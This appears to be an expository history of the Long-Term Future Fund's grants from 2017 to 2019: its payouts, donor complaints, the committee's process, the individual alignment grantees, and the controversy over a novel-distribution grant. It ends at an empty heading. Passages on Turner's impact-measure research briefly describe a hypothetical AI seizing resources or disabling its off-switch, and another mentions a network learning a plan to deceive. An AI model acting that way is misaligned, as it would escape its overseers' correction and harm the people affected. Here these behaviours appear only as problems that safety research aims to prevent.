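# The Long-Term Future Fund's grants to independent alignment researchers, 2017 to 2019

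## The fund and its first two years, 2017 to 2018

The Long-Term Future Fund is a pool of donated money from which a few fund managers make grants meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It opened in February 2017 as one of four funds on the donation platform EA Funds. Until late 2018 it supported only organisations. A new committee then took over and began funding small projects run by individuals, including, from 2019, AI safety researchers who had no employer. The fund's managers have since announced in *Closing the LTFF* that they had decided to close it, and EA Funds has opened a Transformative AI Fund that covers many of the same areas.

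Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out, with evidence and argument, how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. Many give to reduce global poverty or help farm animals. Others worry most about catastrophes that could end or cripple civilisation, and put advanced AI high on that list. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity registered in Britain and the United States, built EA Funds in early 2017. Choosing charities well takes a great deal of time, and CEA's idea, described in *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017), was that a few people should do this work in depth so that other donors could spend their time on something else. According to EA Funds, the platform left CEA in 2020, so CEA was responsible for it throughout 2017 to 2019.

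### How a pooled fund works

Vaughan (2017), in *EA Funds beta launch*, compared the platform to a set of mutual funds. A donor split a gift between four causes (global health, animal welfare, the far future, and the effective altruism community) with one payment and one tax receipt. Each fund's manager then looked for the best charities in that field. The money legally belonged to CEA from the moment the donor gave it. The manager could only recommend grants, and CEA's trustees had to approve them before CEA paid. Donors therefore had to trust both the manager's judgement and CEA's, since CEA would have to settle whatever nobody had planned for. Vaughan's examples included a manager resigning and a manager's term ending with money still in the fund.

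All the first managers worked for GiveWell, which evaluates charities, or for the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker that already dominated several of these fields. CEA chose them because they knew which gaps Open Philanthropy was about to fill, and because the worst case seemed tolerable. If a manager found nothing special, he could give to a charity that Open Philanthropy already supported, and Open Philanthropy could cut its own grant by the same amount, so the donor would in effect have added to its budget. Vaughan hoped the funds might also pay for unusual or risky projects that a foundation would avoid to protect its reputation, and for projects too small or urgent to justify the foundation's approval process. They might also top up charities where Open Philanthropy had reached its own limit on the share of a budget it would fund.

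### Alignment research without an employer

Alignment research is work on how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some of it is experimental and needs computers, data and colleagues. Conceptual alignment research proceeds more by definitions, mathematics and argument, and a person can do a good deal of it at a desk. What that person mainly needs is time, and in 2017 few organisations would pay for it. A university post was one route, though it could bring teaching duties and a need to win grants on topics that reviewers recognised. (A philosopher of science objected in 2018 that this picture was out of date, at least in Europe, where many research posts carry little teaching and applicants can propose their own projects.)

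The alternative was to work as an independent researcher, on savings or a personal grant, with no institution to direct the work or vouch for it. A personal grant gives a researcher time to produce something others can judge without needing other income. The funder, however, has to do the checking alone, without a university or laboratory that has already interviewed the researcher and continues to supervise them.

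### Nick Beckstead's two payouts

Nick Beckstead managed both the Long-Term Future Fund and the fund for the effective altruism community. He was a program officer at Open Philanthropy, where he investigated and recommended grants. He was also a trustee of CEA, and Vaughan disclosed this because CEA might itself receive money. The case for him was that he had spent several years advising a large private donor who gave early funding to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Future of Life Institute and Founders Pledge, among others. Vaughan added that such opportunities might be harder to find because Open Philanthropy had recently entered the field.

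Money came in faster than CEA had expected. By the spring of 2017 EA Funds (2017) counted $118,342 in gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund and another $8,151 a month in standing donations. Payouts were much rarer. The fund made these grants in 2017 and 2018:

| Paid on | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2017 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | $14,838 |
| 15 August 2018 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $488,994 |
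| 15 August 2018 | Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | $174,021 |
| 15 August 2018 | Centre for Effective Altruism | $162,537 |
| 15 August 2018 | 80,000 Hours | $91,450 |
| 30 November 2018 | AI safety summer school (Jan Kulveit) | $21,000 |
| 30 November 2018 | Online forecasting community (Ozzie Gooen) | $20,000 |
| 30 November 2018 | AI Safety Unconference (Orpheus Lummis and Vaughn DiMarco) | $4,500 |
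| 30 November 2018 | MIRI | $40,000 |
| 30 November 2018 | Ought | $10,000 |

Beckstead made the grants of March 2017 and August 2018, which totalled $931,840 and all went to organisations. The fund first gave money to individuals in November 2018. Those named were organising events or building a forecasting platform, and none received a salary for alignment research.

The grant to BERI came closest to a bet on a person. BERI was new, and was set up to give researchers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) administrative and technical help that a university could not supply quickly. Its founder, Andrew Critch, had asked for $50,000. In EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017), Beckstead wrote that he made the grant because the idea made sense, he knew Critch and thought him able to carry it out, and he could check after a year or two whether it had helped. He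 gave all the money the fund then held, and other donor money under his influence covered the rest. In its first month, the fund was thus already considering personal knowledge of the applicant and was willing to back a reasonable attempt.

### The complaints of 2018

After that the fund paid nothing for almost seventeen months. By early April 2018 it held $348,167, or 95% of all it had ever received, and donors had begun to complain on the movement's online forum. The money was held in cash and earned no interest, and nobody had published a schedule for spending it. In a survey at the end of 2017, organisations in the movement had valued a donation made a year later at 12% less than the same donation made immediately. At that rate, a year's delay would have reduced the value of the fund's money by about $42,000, though the donor who cited the survey thought 12% surprisingly high. The comparison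 with the other funds did the most damage, because their managers also worked full time elsewhere but were making grants. In the spring of 2018 one of them paid out $1.5 million in a single grant and the other made more than a dozen grants in one round.

Beckstead posted an update that April. He was some months behind a schedule he had never made public, and he meant to spend everything by 1 July. After that, he expected to make grants about once a year, mostly to organisations he had supported before. He would not review unsolicited proposals for new projects of one or two people, because he had no time to check the applicants' competence and plans properly. He worried less about wasting money than about choosing a bad project, which might represent important ideas poorly, or fail and then linger, keeping a better one from taking its place. He rarely gave much thought to an unsolicited proposal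 unless someone he trusted strongly recommended it, so an independent researcher without such a backer could expect little from the fund. These concerns about vetting carried over to the committee that took over the fund.

He pointed such applicants to EA Grants, which CEA had started in June 2017 because few donors paid directly for small projects run by individuals, according to its *Announcing Effective Altruism Grants* (2017). The first round allocated £369,924 of a £500,000 budget, according to CEA's *Effective Altruism Grants project update*, but the next round was repeatedly delayed. A forum user replying to one of the spring's complaints mentioned an application whose opening date had moved back a month every month since November 2017, and in July 2018 the programme was still closed, with no reopening date. CEA later ended the programme, and its *Effective Altruism Grants* page now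 refers applicants to EA Funds. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) was another possibility. Its *BERI Grant Proposal 2017* (2017) included plans to support individual researchers alongside larger groups, though only occasionally with money, and it invited proposals in mid-2018. Open Philanthropy had by far the most to give but too few staff to look into a $10,000 request from a stranger. That left private donors, some of whom paid a friend's flights or living costs for a few months. All of these routes favoured people a funder already knew.

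On 22 July a longer complaint appeared on the forum. It put the fund's balance at more than $1 million, asked CEA to appoint more managers, and urged donors to stop giving until something changed. Beckstead replied that he had just recommended grants that would use up the entire balance. He added that an influx of cryptocurrency donations had made this more pressing.

Beckstead explained those grants in EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018), which covers both his funds. MIRI, a nonprofit that does conceptual alignment research, got 53% of the Long-Term Future Fund's $917,002. The other recipients were CFAR, which taught reasoning skills in workshops; 80,000 Hours, which gave careers advice; and CEA, for a new project to expand academic research on global priorities. Beckstead thought these groups were much less short of money than they used to be. He suggested they use the grants to save staff time,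 for instance by subsidising childcare or better electronics, but left them free to do otherwise. He set the sums roughly by number of staff, with some tilt towards MIRI. He excluded university groups because their rules made such spending difficult, which an administrator at an Oxford institute confirmed from her own experience. He referred readers to Open Philanthropy's write-ups for his opinion of each organisation.

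Many donors were unimpressed. One anonymous critic thought that anyone with a passing knowledge of the movement could have written the rationale in three minutes. Others made the more serious criticism that any donor to the fund would have thought of these charities unaided, and that Open Philanthropy already funded them. This left the fund's purpose unclear.

Beckstead answered that the fund's page had described grants of this kind. It described support for organisations working on long-term outcomes and listed several that he had backed before. He argued that the natural reading was "You are giving money for Nick Beckstead to regrant at his discretion". He conceded one error. The page's reasons not to donate included a warning to those who preferred established organisations that his habit of funding newer ones was "likely" to continue, and he now thought the word should have been "may".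 Circumstances had also changed. EA Grants had appeared, he had met fewer new organisations worth funding than he expected, and Open Philanthropy had increased its support for the established ones.

He was largely right about the wording of the page, and CEA had never promised donors that the fund would pay individuals. But the launch post had presented unusual, risky and very small projects as a reason to give through the funds, and in seventeen months only the BERI grant fit that description. The claim that Open Philanthropy could have made the August grants itself is only half true, because Beckstead had wanted to give these groups more than he could through Open Philanthropy, his employer. Vaughan had listed topping up grants as one use, but it was the use for which donors least needed an expert.

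### A new committee

In its reply that summer, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2018) admitted that it had moved staff from EA Funds to other projects early in the year, and said it regretted not telling donors. Its reported balances had been too high because they included donations that had not yet arrived, and some of the largest of these came from people trying out the website. CEA also withdrew its claim that the managed funds would significantly improve the average donation. It had assumed that the managers would easily find good grants their own institutions hesitated to make, which had not always happened. It now said that a donor who knew of an early-stage project through personal contacts might well do better than the funds.

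In the same post, Beckstead explained why he was stepping down, which he had already told CEA he wanted to do when he drafted his April update. He had planned to use the fund for grants he wanted to make but could not make through Open Philanthropy, and this was meant to take him little extra time. He found fewer such grants than he had expected, and the time needed to look for more seemed better spent on his main job. He thought the fund should go to people who could not make most of their grants by other means and for whom it would be worth close attention. New managers would also bring more varied judgement to the field, which was a real concern at the time. The *2018 AI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey written partly for donors, called Beckstead probably the most important financer of AI safety work and described the field's dependence on one person, however able, as unhealthy.

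CEA replaced the single manager with a committee. It looked for members who were respected in the community, had some funding experience and could make grants about twice a year. According to *Announcing new EA Funds management teams*, the chair was Matt Fallshaw, a businessman who had helped build and host the movement's first online forums. The other members were Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu, with Beckstead and Jonas Vollmer as advisers.

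One sceptic doubted this would help, reasoning that if the fund's bar had really been lower than Open Philanthropy's, Beckstead would have made the smaller grants in the ordinary course of his work. But Beckstead had not invited applications. When the committee did, more than 50 small projects applied within a very short window, according to EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018). The committee would have been interested in giving them about $250,000, roughly twice what the fund then held.

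## Who was funded in 2018 and 2019, and how decisions were made

The new committee did not have time to study every promising application in its first round, in November 2018, so it left part of the roughly $120,000 available unspent, according to EA Funds. Three more rounds followed in 2019. Over the four rounds, CEA paid 54 grants on the committee's recommendation, worth about $1.85 million in total. Thirteen of them, worth $326,000, went to individuals for alignment research or training for it.

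### The four rounds

After the first round, Zhu, Toner and colleagues (2018), in *Long Term Future Fund November grant decisions*, guessed that applications of similar quality would arrive every three months, enough to justify about $800,000 a year for small projects. If small projects took 40% of the money and established organisations 60%, the fund could use about $2 million a year. It paid out $1.76 million in 2019, close to the guess, but only 14% went to established organisations. These were MIRI, CFAR and Ought, a nonprofit that tries to put alignment ideas to practical use.

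| Round | Grants paid | Total paid | To CFAR, MIRI and Ought | To individuals for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 5 | $95,500 | $50,000 (52%) | none |
| April 2019 | 21 | $875,150 | $250,000 (29%) | $130,000 (15%) |
| August 2019 | 13 | $415,697 | none | $83,000 (20%) |
| November 2019 | 15 | $466,000 | none | $113,000 (24%) |
| All four | 54 | $1,852,347 | $300,000 (16%) | $326,000 (18%) |

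Published totals for the three rounds of 2019 disagree, and anyone comparing accounts of the fund will meet more than one figure for each.

In April 2019, the committee announced its choices before CEA had approved them. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) recommended 23 grants worth $923,150 on the movement's online forum. The EA Funds page for the round, *April 2019* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019), lists 21 grants worth $875,150, because CEA did not make two of the recommended grants, of $20,000 and $28,000. Individuals doing alignment work received 14% of the recommended total, and the three established organisations received 27%.

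The August figures are harder to reconcile. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) gives a total of $415,697, which matches the sum of its 13 grants. The forum version (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019) gives a total of $439,197 for the same 13 recipients, but its listed grants add up to only $409,197. The two lists differ by $6,500 because a fiction writer has $20,000 in the first and $13,500 in the second. The forum total is also $30,000 higher than the sum of its own list. The committee had recommended money for an unnamed person who then took funding from another source, so possibly somebody removed that grant from the list and forgot to change the total. The better total to use is $415,697.

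Habryka's (2019) page on the November 2019 grants lists the total as $466,000 at the top and $471,000 at the end. The grants add up to $466,000. The version he posted on the forum, *Long-Term Future Fund* (Habryka, 2019), listed one grant at $2,000 more than the page does, and a reader there noticed a second grant listed as both $23,000 and $20,000. These two differences account for the $5,000 gap.

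The rest of the money went to a wide range of projects. In April the fund granted $167,000 for forecasting, split between the prediction website Metaculus and two people building their own tools. In the same round it supported a meeting place for rationalists in Moscow, a postdoctoral researcher in psychology at Harvard and a one-day conference on biological risk. The largest grants in the later rounds were $75,080 for research on AI policy and $62,000 for the staff of a group of British members of Parliament concerned with future generations.

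Established organisations are absent after April partly because of timing and partly by choice. In August the committee recommended another $150,000 for CFAR, which would have been 27% of an enlarged round, but it did not make the grant because CFAR found the money elsewhere. When a reader of the explanations for the November 2019 round asked why so few of its grants were large or repeated, Habryka replied that small projects were especially short of money because Open Philanthropy and other large funders concentrated on organisations. He wanted the fund to support a project until it had done enough for those funders to judge it. The reader was unconvinced, saying that of about seven organisations they knew well, with between 3 and 40 staff, around half were frustrated with the funding they could get.

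### The individuals funded for alignment work

| Person | Round | Sum | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | April 2019 | $30,000 | One or more terms free of teaching, for doctoral research on limiting an AI system's side effects |
| Anand Srinivasan | April 2019 | $30,000 | Proving what a given AI system can and cannot represent |
| Nikhil Kunapuli | April 2019 | $30,000 | Lessons for AI safety from the way living systems cope with change |
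| David Girardo | April 2019 | $30,000 | Mathematical building blocks for describing things at several levels of detail |
| Orpheus Lummis | April 2019 | $10,000 | Self-study in machine learning and AI safety before a PhD |
| Stag Lynn | August 2019 | $23,000 | A year of learning technical skills for AI safety work |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | August 2019 | $30,000 | About a year and a half of mathematical research on systems that reason about themselves |
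| Alexander Siegenfeld | August 2019 | $20,000 | Better mathematics for describing complex systems at different scales |
| Joar Skalse | August 2019 | $10,000 | Learning machine learning, so as to start safety research sooner |
| Vojtěch Kovařík | November 2019 | $43,000 | A year of research visits, to move from mathematics into AI safety |
| John Wentworth | November 2019 | $30,000 | A theory of how an agent can simplify a world it is itself part of |
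| Daniel Demski | November 2019 | $30,000 | Foundations of decision theory |
| Joe Collman | November 2019 | $10,000 | Self-study, and research on having AI systems debate each other |

Seven of the 13 received $30,000 and three received $10,000. The larger grants were mostly for research and the smaller ones mostly for study.

The table leaves out some related grants. Tegan McCaslin received $30,000 in April and $40,000 in November to study how AI is likely to develop. Sören Mindermann received $36,982 to supplement his stipend for about two years of a machine learning doctorate at Oxford, but the doctorate was to focus on AI strategy, meaning how governments, companies and others should handle the technology. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about alignment, and hoped to become a researcher himself in the process. Including these grants would raise the individuals' share of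 the four rounds from 18% to about 25%. The fund also gave $95,000 over the three rounds of 2019 to AI Safety Camp, a training programme in which newcomers work in teams on a research question.

### What the April applicants proposed

Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student in computer science, supported himself by teaching and wanted the grant to replace that income for one or more terms. He studied impact measures, which score how much an AI system changes its surroundings so that designers can discourage it from changing them too much. In the standard thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips converts everything it can reach into paperclips because its instructions set no limit. Turner wanted an equation under which such a machine would make a few thousand and leave the rest of the world alone.

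The obvious approach is to list the things a system must not disturb, but no list is long enough. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, looks instead at what the system would be *able* to do after acting. Its designers give it a collection of other goals, which may have nothing to do with the task. Before each action it estimates how well it could pursue each of these goals if it took the action, and how well if it did nothing. Any difference counts against the action. In outline, the score for taking action *a* in situation *s* is

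R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where R is the reward for the task, Qᵢ is the system's ability to achieve goal *i*, ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there are two such goals, and that after doing nothing the machine could achieve each to a value of 10. Bending some wire into paperclips uses up the wire and lowers one value to 9, for a penalty of 1 (taking λ as 1). Seizing a steel mill would help with almost any goal and might raise the values to 50 and 40, for a penalty of 70. Because the formula uses absolute differences, it penalizes gains in ability as much as losses, which discourages a machine from accumulating power. If people are about to switch the machine off, doing nothing leaves it unable to achieve anything, while disabling the switch preserves its abilities, so disabling the switch incurs a large penalty. The machine's behavior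 depends heavily on the choice of goals, on what counts as doing nothing, and on λ. If λ is too low the penalty has little effect, and if it is too high the machine will do nothing.

Turner described this as stopping agents from "overfitting their environments". A statistical model overfits when it matches one set of data so closely that it fails on others. Similarly, a paperclip machine leaves a world that suits its own goal and hardly any other. He also planned to work on mild optimisation (pursuing a goal without going to extremes) and corrigibility (a system's tendency to let people correct it or shut it down), both from MIRI's research agenda.

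Anand Srinivasan wanted a mathematical framework in which researchers could use a system's architecture and training to prove that its internal workings are safe. He observed that researchers already judge some powerful programs safe by intuition. They don't worry that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, will plot against its makers, because it can represent only patterns on a Go board and sequences of future moves. But intuition can fail when a system finds solutions its designers never imagined, and companies in a race have reason to convince themselves that their products are safe.

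There are precedents for proofs of this kind. A neural network with a single layer cannot learn to answer "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on, however long it is trained, because no straight line separates the cases that should get "yes" from those that should get "no". A safety proof would have to show that a network cannot learn something far vaguer, such as a plan to deceive. That seems feasible for a program that sees only Go boards, but it is much harder for one that has learned from descriptions of the whole world, since a harmful plan might be made entirely of ordinary ideas that the program needs for its work.

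Nikhil Kunapuli looked to biology for help with two recognised problems in AI safety: safe exploration, which is learning by trial and error without making a disastrous trial, and robustness to distributional shift, which is continuing to behave well when conditions differ from those in training. He pointed out in his application that both problems also arise in nature. A mutation may do nothing, harm the organism or help it. If it helps, it also changes the conditions for every other species in the ecosystem, and the ecosystem then either settles into a new state or collapses.

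Most mutations do not kill the organisms that carry them or destroy ecosystems, though one might expect most changes to be ruinous in an organism with tens of thousands of interacting genes or an ecosystem with billions of organisms. Kunapuli wanted to understand why, and to use the answer to clarify the corresponding ideas in AI. To apply the analogy, someone would still have to identify which features make genomes or ecosystems robust, and then find out whether an AI system could share them. The evidence is also biased, because the ecosystems available for study are the ones that have not collapsed.

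David Girardo's proposal is the hardest to explain, partly because Alex Zhu's write-up described his approach in one sentence. Girardo was looking for the basic elements from which to build hierarchical abstractions, which are descriptions of the same thing at several levels. A person is also a collection of cells and of atoms, and may be a member of a family. People move between these levels easily, but it is hard to say exactly how a description at one level relates to a description at another. Girardo drew on theoretical neuroscience and several branches of mathematics, including category theory, which studies structures through the relations between them. This could matter for alignment partly because a system meant to care about people needs a concept of a person that still works after it learns more about cells or atoms. The project's title, about connecting "the internal and external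 views of value synthesis", suggests that he wanted to link how an agent's values look to the agent with how they look to an observer.

Zhu described the work of Srinivasan, Kunapuli and Girardo as deconfusion research, MIRI's term for work meant to make vague ideas about AI safety precise enough to reason with. Researchers at MIRI were to assess the results. Lummis asked for time to study, and planned to work through the standard textbooks, write well-known learning algorithms from scratch and start a public index of AI safety papers, with a side project on a tool for deciding which Wikipedia articles most needed improvement.

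### The later proposals

The August and November grants included more work of a similar kind. Gietelink Oldenziel studied self-reference, which causes problems for a machine that must reason about other machines like itself. A well-known result in logic implies that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. A machine that trusts only what it can prove therefore has difficulty proving that a successor using the same rules will reach only true conclusions. Siegenfeld, a physics student at MIT, wanted a better mathematical account of how the description of a complex system changes with the scale of observation, a question close to Girardo's.

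Wentworth also worked on abstraction for embedded agents, which are part of the world they try to understand. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it and must rely on summaries, as an engineer uses the temperature of a gas and ignores the positions of its molecules. Wentworth wanted a general theory of these summaries, and planned to test his ideas on real systems so that he would find mistakes quickly.

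Demski planned to spend the first few months finishing a joint paper on decision theory. Economists and philosophers often model a rational agent as one that assigns probabilities to possible worlds and values to outcomes, and chooses whatever has the highest expected value. The paper was to derive this picture from weaker assumptions, in these steps:

1. Assume that in each possible world *w*, if the agent knew it was in that world, it would have preferences among its actions.
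2. If those preferences satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern (a standard set of consistency conditions), a utility function U_w can represent them.
3. Compare overall plans across worlds by a modest rule, which prefers one plan to another if it does at least as well in every world and better in at least one.
4. Apply a version of the complete class theorem. Roughly, it establishes that a plan π to which this rule prefers no other maximises Σ p_w · U_w(π) for some set of non-negative weights p_w.

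The weights act like probabilities, so an agent that merely avoids plainly inferior plans behaves as if it had beliefs about which world it is in. Demski expected the theorem to prove enough that the paper could drop one or more of the axioms in the second step. But the axioms do not fix the scale of a utility function. Doubling U_w while halving p_w leaves every choice the same, so reading the weights as beliefs requires some way of comparing utilities between worlds.

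Collman's project concerned AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge chooses between them. Proponents hope that false arguments are easier to expose than to defend, so that people could supervise systems that know more than the people do. Collman planned to study debate under the guidance of David Krueger, an established researcher, while learning the necessary machine learning. Kovařík, a mathematician who had also worked on game theory, had just finished an internship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had not yet settled on a direction.

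### From nearly 100 applications to 23

In comments under the Long-Term Future Fund's post, Habryka described how the committee reached its April decisions. Applications had been open for about a month when an unexpected donation of around $715,000 arrived, and the committee reopened them for another two weeks. Nearly 100 people and organisations applied. The committee chose from these applicants, and Habryka later said the fund's structure gave him little chance to encourage projects nobody had proposed.

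The committee entered all the applications in a spreadsheet, with a column for each manager and for the two advisers. Each could score an application from −5 to +5, working mostly alone, and abstained when they had a conflict of interest. The managers then held a series of video meetings to discuss every application that at least one person liked. When they decided they needed more information, someone would call the applicant or write to a referee and report back at the next meeting.

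Between meetings, Habryka spoke individually with applicants and other managers, often about more basic disagreements, such as whether a whole line of research could work or how much of the money should go to individuals. Many scores changed as a result. By the end, almost every application the committee funded had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3. That total is easy to reach, since two scores of +3 would exceed it even if a third person gave −2.

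Some managers disliked the outcome. Habryka thought the method favoured projects that everybody considered vaguely good but nobody was very enthusiastic about. About halfway through the month of review, the committee therefore tried a different method. Each manager proposed how to spend 15% of the budget and how to spend 45% of it. Grants in a manager's 15% would go ahead largely at that person's discretion unless another manager vetoed them. The committee then added grants from the 45% lists until the money ran out. If all five managers had chosen different projects for their 15%, three quarters of the budget would have gone to grants chosen by a single manager.

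The second method changed only two grants, adding one and removing another, and the committee adopted that result. This is weak evidence about the two methods in general, because the managers had already discussed the applications at length and knew each other's opinions. A committee that began with individual allocations might have interviewed different people and chosen different grants. Even so, the similar results suggest that the April grants did not depend much on how the committee counted support. The manager most in favor of a grant usually wrote the public explanation for it. Habryka wrote 15 of the 23 explanations, including those for Turner and Lummis, and Zhu wrote the three on deconfusion research.

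Habryka also listed common reasons for rejection. He expected some plans to fail, often because they attempted something very ambitious with few resources or because the applicant's earlier work was not good enough. Other projects carried risks that the applicant had overlooked, and explaining them would have taken too long. Several applicants seemed to have sent the same proposal to many funders, and he could not understand some proposals. Other plans looked sound, but he had no time to find out whether the applicant could carry them out.

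### The $10,000 minimum

The fund rejected a few applicants because they had asked for less than its $10,000 minimum. Habryka justified the minimum by the cost of handling each grant, which he put at roughly $2,000 in CEA staff time, besides some other risks. He stressed that this estimate was his own. If it is right, handling would add 200% to the cost of a $1,000 grant, 20% to a $10,000 grant, and 7% to a $30,000 grant.

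When a reader expressed surprise at the figure, he explained how he had calculated it. He assumed that payments took up all of one full-time employee's time and half of another's. Each could have earned about $150,000 elsewhere, and CEA would pay each $60,000, around 30% of which would go to tax. That gives ($150,000 + $18,000) × 1.5, or $252,000 a year. With fewer than 100 grants a year, the average came to between $2,000 and $3,000 per grant. He guessed that one additional grant would cost about half the average, or $1,000 to $2,000.

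Commenters challenged this estimate. One calculated that it valued staff time at about $85 an hour and implied that each additional grant would take 12 to 24 hours, which seemed a lot for exchanging bank details, transferring money and keeping accounts. Another objected to counting the employee's entire forgone salary, since most of it would never have gone to charity. Counting only a tenth of it, plus the CEA salary, gives ($15,000 + $60,000) × 1.5, or $112,500 a year, which is about $1,100 a grant if CEA makes 100. Habryka preferred to count all the money that people in the movement would have had, but accepted that his first figure had been too high. The staffing was also uncertain, because the full-time employee he had in mind worked on EA Grants, a separate CEA programme, while the number of grants came from EA Funds.

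A more basic criticism came from a commenter who accepted the $2,000 handling cost but opposed a fixed minimum grant. The commenter argued that a grant is worth making whenever its benefit exceeds its size plus the handling cost, so a $5,000 grant needs to do $7,000 worth of good. A minimum would exclude small projects, some of which the commenter thought might do ten times as much good as they cost, and would encourage people to ask for more than they needed. The commenter proposed that managers instead add the handling cost to each small request and then judge it in the ordinary way. Someone else worried that this would give managers another reason to prefer applicants who were easy to assess.

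The criticism of the $10,000 minimum seems right. Handling costs are a good reason to expect more from a small grant, and at $2,000 they would rule out most grants of a few hundred dollars, but they do not justify a minimum that high. It particularly affected people like independent researchers, who might need only a few months' rent. Three of the 13 individuals in the table received exactly the minimum.

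### CEA's checks

As before, CEA had to approve every recommendation. After the committee had assessed the projects, CEA checked whether each grant fitted its purposes as a charity and whether it could make the payment in practice. The fund did not mention CEA reassessing the quality of the research. When a reader asked whether CEA would follow the recommendations automatically, Habryka said he expected one or two grants to prove impractical and the rest to go through without trouble. CEA paid 21 of the 23. Of the other two, one did not meet CEA's legal requirements for grants to individuals, and a private donor funded the other before CEA had decided.

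Grantees had considerable freedom. Habryka wrote that his comments about how he hoped people would use a grant were meant to explain his thinking and were not binding. Grantees had to spend the money in some way on the project they had applied for, and follow any legal restrictions CEA imposed.

The April explanations appeared while CEA was still checking the recommendations, so these could still change. The fund's page gives the payout date as 21 March 2019, but recipients cannot have received their money then. When the August explanations appeared, most of that round's money had already been paid out. The explanations for the November 2019 round appeared after all of its money had been paid out.

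## The objection that the grants lacked public evidence

Readers of the April 2019 explanations could object to a grant before CEA had paid anyone. They objected little to the alignment research and mostly to community work, meaning projects that bring people into the movement, train them or support them between jobs. The sharpest objections were about a novel.

### A novel for young mathematicians

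Mikhail Yagudin asked for $28,000 to give away printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg. The book is a fan novel by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. A Russian effective altruism group had spoken to the organisers of both competitions, who were willing to hand out the books as prizes. The application mentioned medalists, but Habryka later clarified that all of the roughly 650 competitors would receive a set.

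That comes to $43 a set. A reader thought this was high, and Yagudin replied that it was an upper limit. He expected to pay $34 to $40 a set for Kyiv, and less per set for the larger print run. The novel is about 2,000 pages long and would fill four hardback volumes.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's forum post, Habryka asked how the novel affects readers, whether olympiad competitors are good recipients, and whether the team could carry out the plan.

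Habryka reported that a substantial number of the movement's leading people had come to it through the novel and credited it with shaping how they worked on the long-term future. Some of them were receiving grants in the same round, and some sat on the committee. He thought the book taught readers to treat the world as something they can understand, and he believed that lacking this habit often kept people from influencing the distant future. In his account, readers follow a character's thoughts as he forms a hypothesis, makes a prediction and drops the hypothesis when the prediction fails. Real findings, for instance about cognitive biases and genetic selection, limit what can happen in the plot, so the characters have to use them. Readers can also use the methods the book teaches to work out its mysteries before the end, as many have done.

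The theory is plausible, but his evidence came from people who had read the novel and then joined the movement. He estimated that hundreds of thousands of people had read it, and the great majority of them cannot have joined. Nobody knows how many of those who did join would have found the movement some other way.

His case for the competitors was stronger. He argued that olympiads select heavily for intelligence and to some extent for conscientiousness and creativity, and that the competitors have not yet chosen a university. At events run by SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted school students, he had found the participants generous and ambitious. Since many competitors are minors, he thought it important not to put social pressure on them, and he relied on the olympiads' experience with safeguarding.

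A reader asked Habryka why he favoured mathematics over science or engineering. He answered that SPARC and its European counterpart, ESPR, could take in students whom the book inspired, that the mathematics competitions attract the strongest people, and that mathematical skill is closer to what alignment research needs. Someone else cited a 2018 paper by Agarwal and Gaule, who found that gold medalists at the international olympiad were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with doctorates from the ten best American mathematics departments. That is a good reason to be interested in olympiad winners, but it doesn't show whether a novel would change what they do.

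Habryka called the team the weakest link in his argument. He did not know Yagudin, had little information about his colleagues and had received no strong endorsement of them. But they were working with SPARC, which also gave out books of this kind, and with the people behind a Russian edition of the novel, who had distributed more than 7,000 copies. He saw little that could go badly wrong and recommended the grant.

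### Morgan's critique

The longest objection came from a reader whom Yagudin addressed as Morgan. Morgan judged the grant by effective altruism's description of itself as using evidence and careful analysis to find the best ways to help, rather than doing what feels right. The fund was in effect claiming that printing this novel was among the best available uses of $28,000 for the long-term future, and Morgan could find no evidence or careful analysis behind that claim.

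Morgan wrote that if the purpose was to interest competitors in effective altruism, the novel was an odd choice because it has little to do with the subject. *The Life You Can Save*, *Doing Good Better* and *80,000 Hours* are all about effective altruism and cost much less than $43. A link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would be free and might work better. If the purpose was to teach reasoning, Morgan argued, the fund had picked the people who needed it least, since olympiad medalists presumably know Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence).

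Morgan also disliked the oral agreements with the organisers, because a well-run group does not promise books before it has the money. If the Russian group did have the money, the grant would free $28,000 for some other purpose that nobody had described.

Morgan anticipated the reply that the fund exists to take risks and partly accepted it. The EA Funds' global health fund openly made grants that were harder to justify than GiveWell's usual recommendations. But Morgan argued that a grant without data behind it needs especially strong reasoning. Morgan also pointed out that the movement's own introduction recommended EA Funds to newcomers as the place to give effectively, and argued that EA Funds could not both fill that role and make risky bets. Morgan thought that a newcomer who came across this grant would be "utterly disenchanted by the entire movement", and that the money should go elsewhere.

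Habryka restated the critique as a list of claims and asked whether he had understood it. Morgan replied with a more moderate position, saying that publicly checkable evidence was ideal but strong reasoning could substitute for it. Morgan thought the books might well do some good, but saw little reason to think they would do more than the alternatives, in total or per dollar. Morgan did not insist that a risky fund should stop being the standard recommendation. The main complaint on that point was that donors could not easily tell how often the funds took risks.

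### The replies

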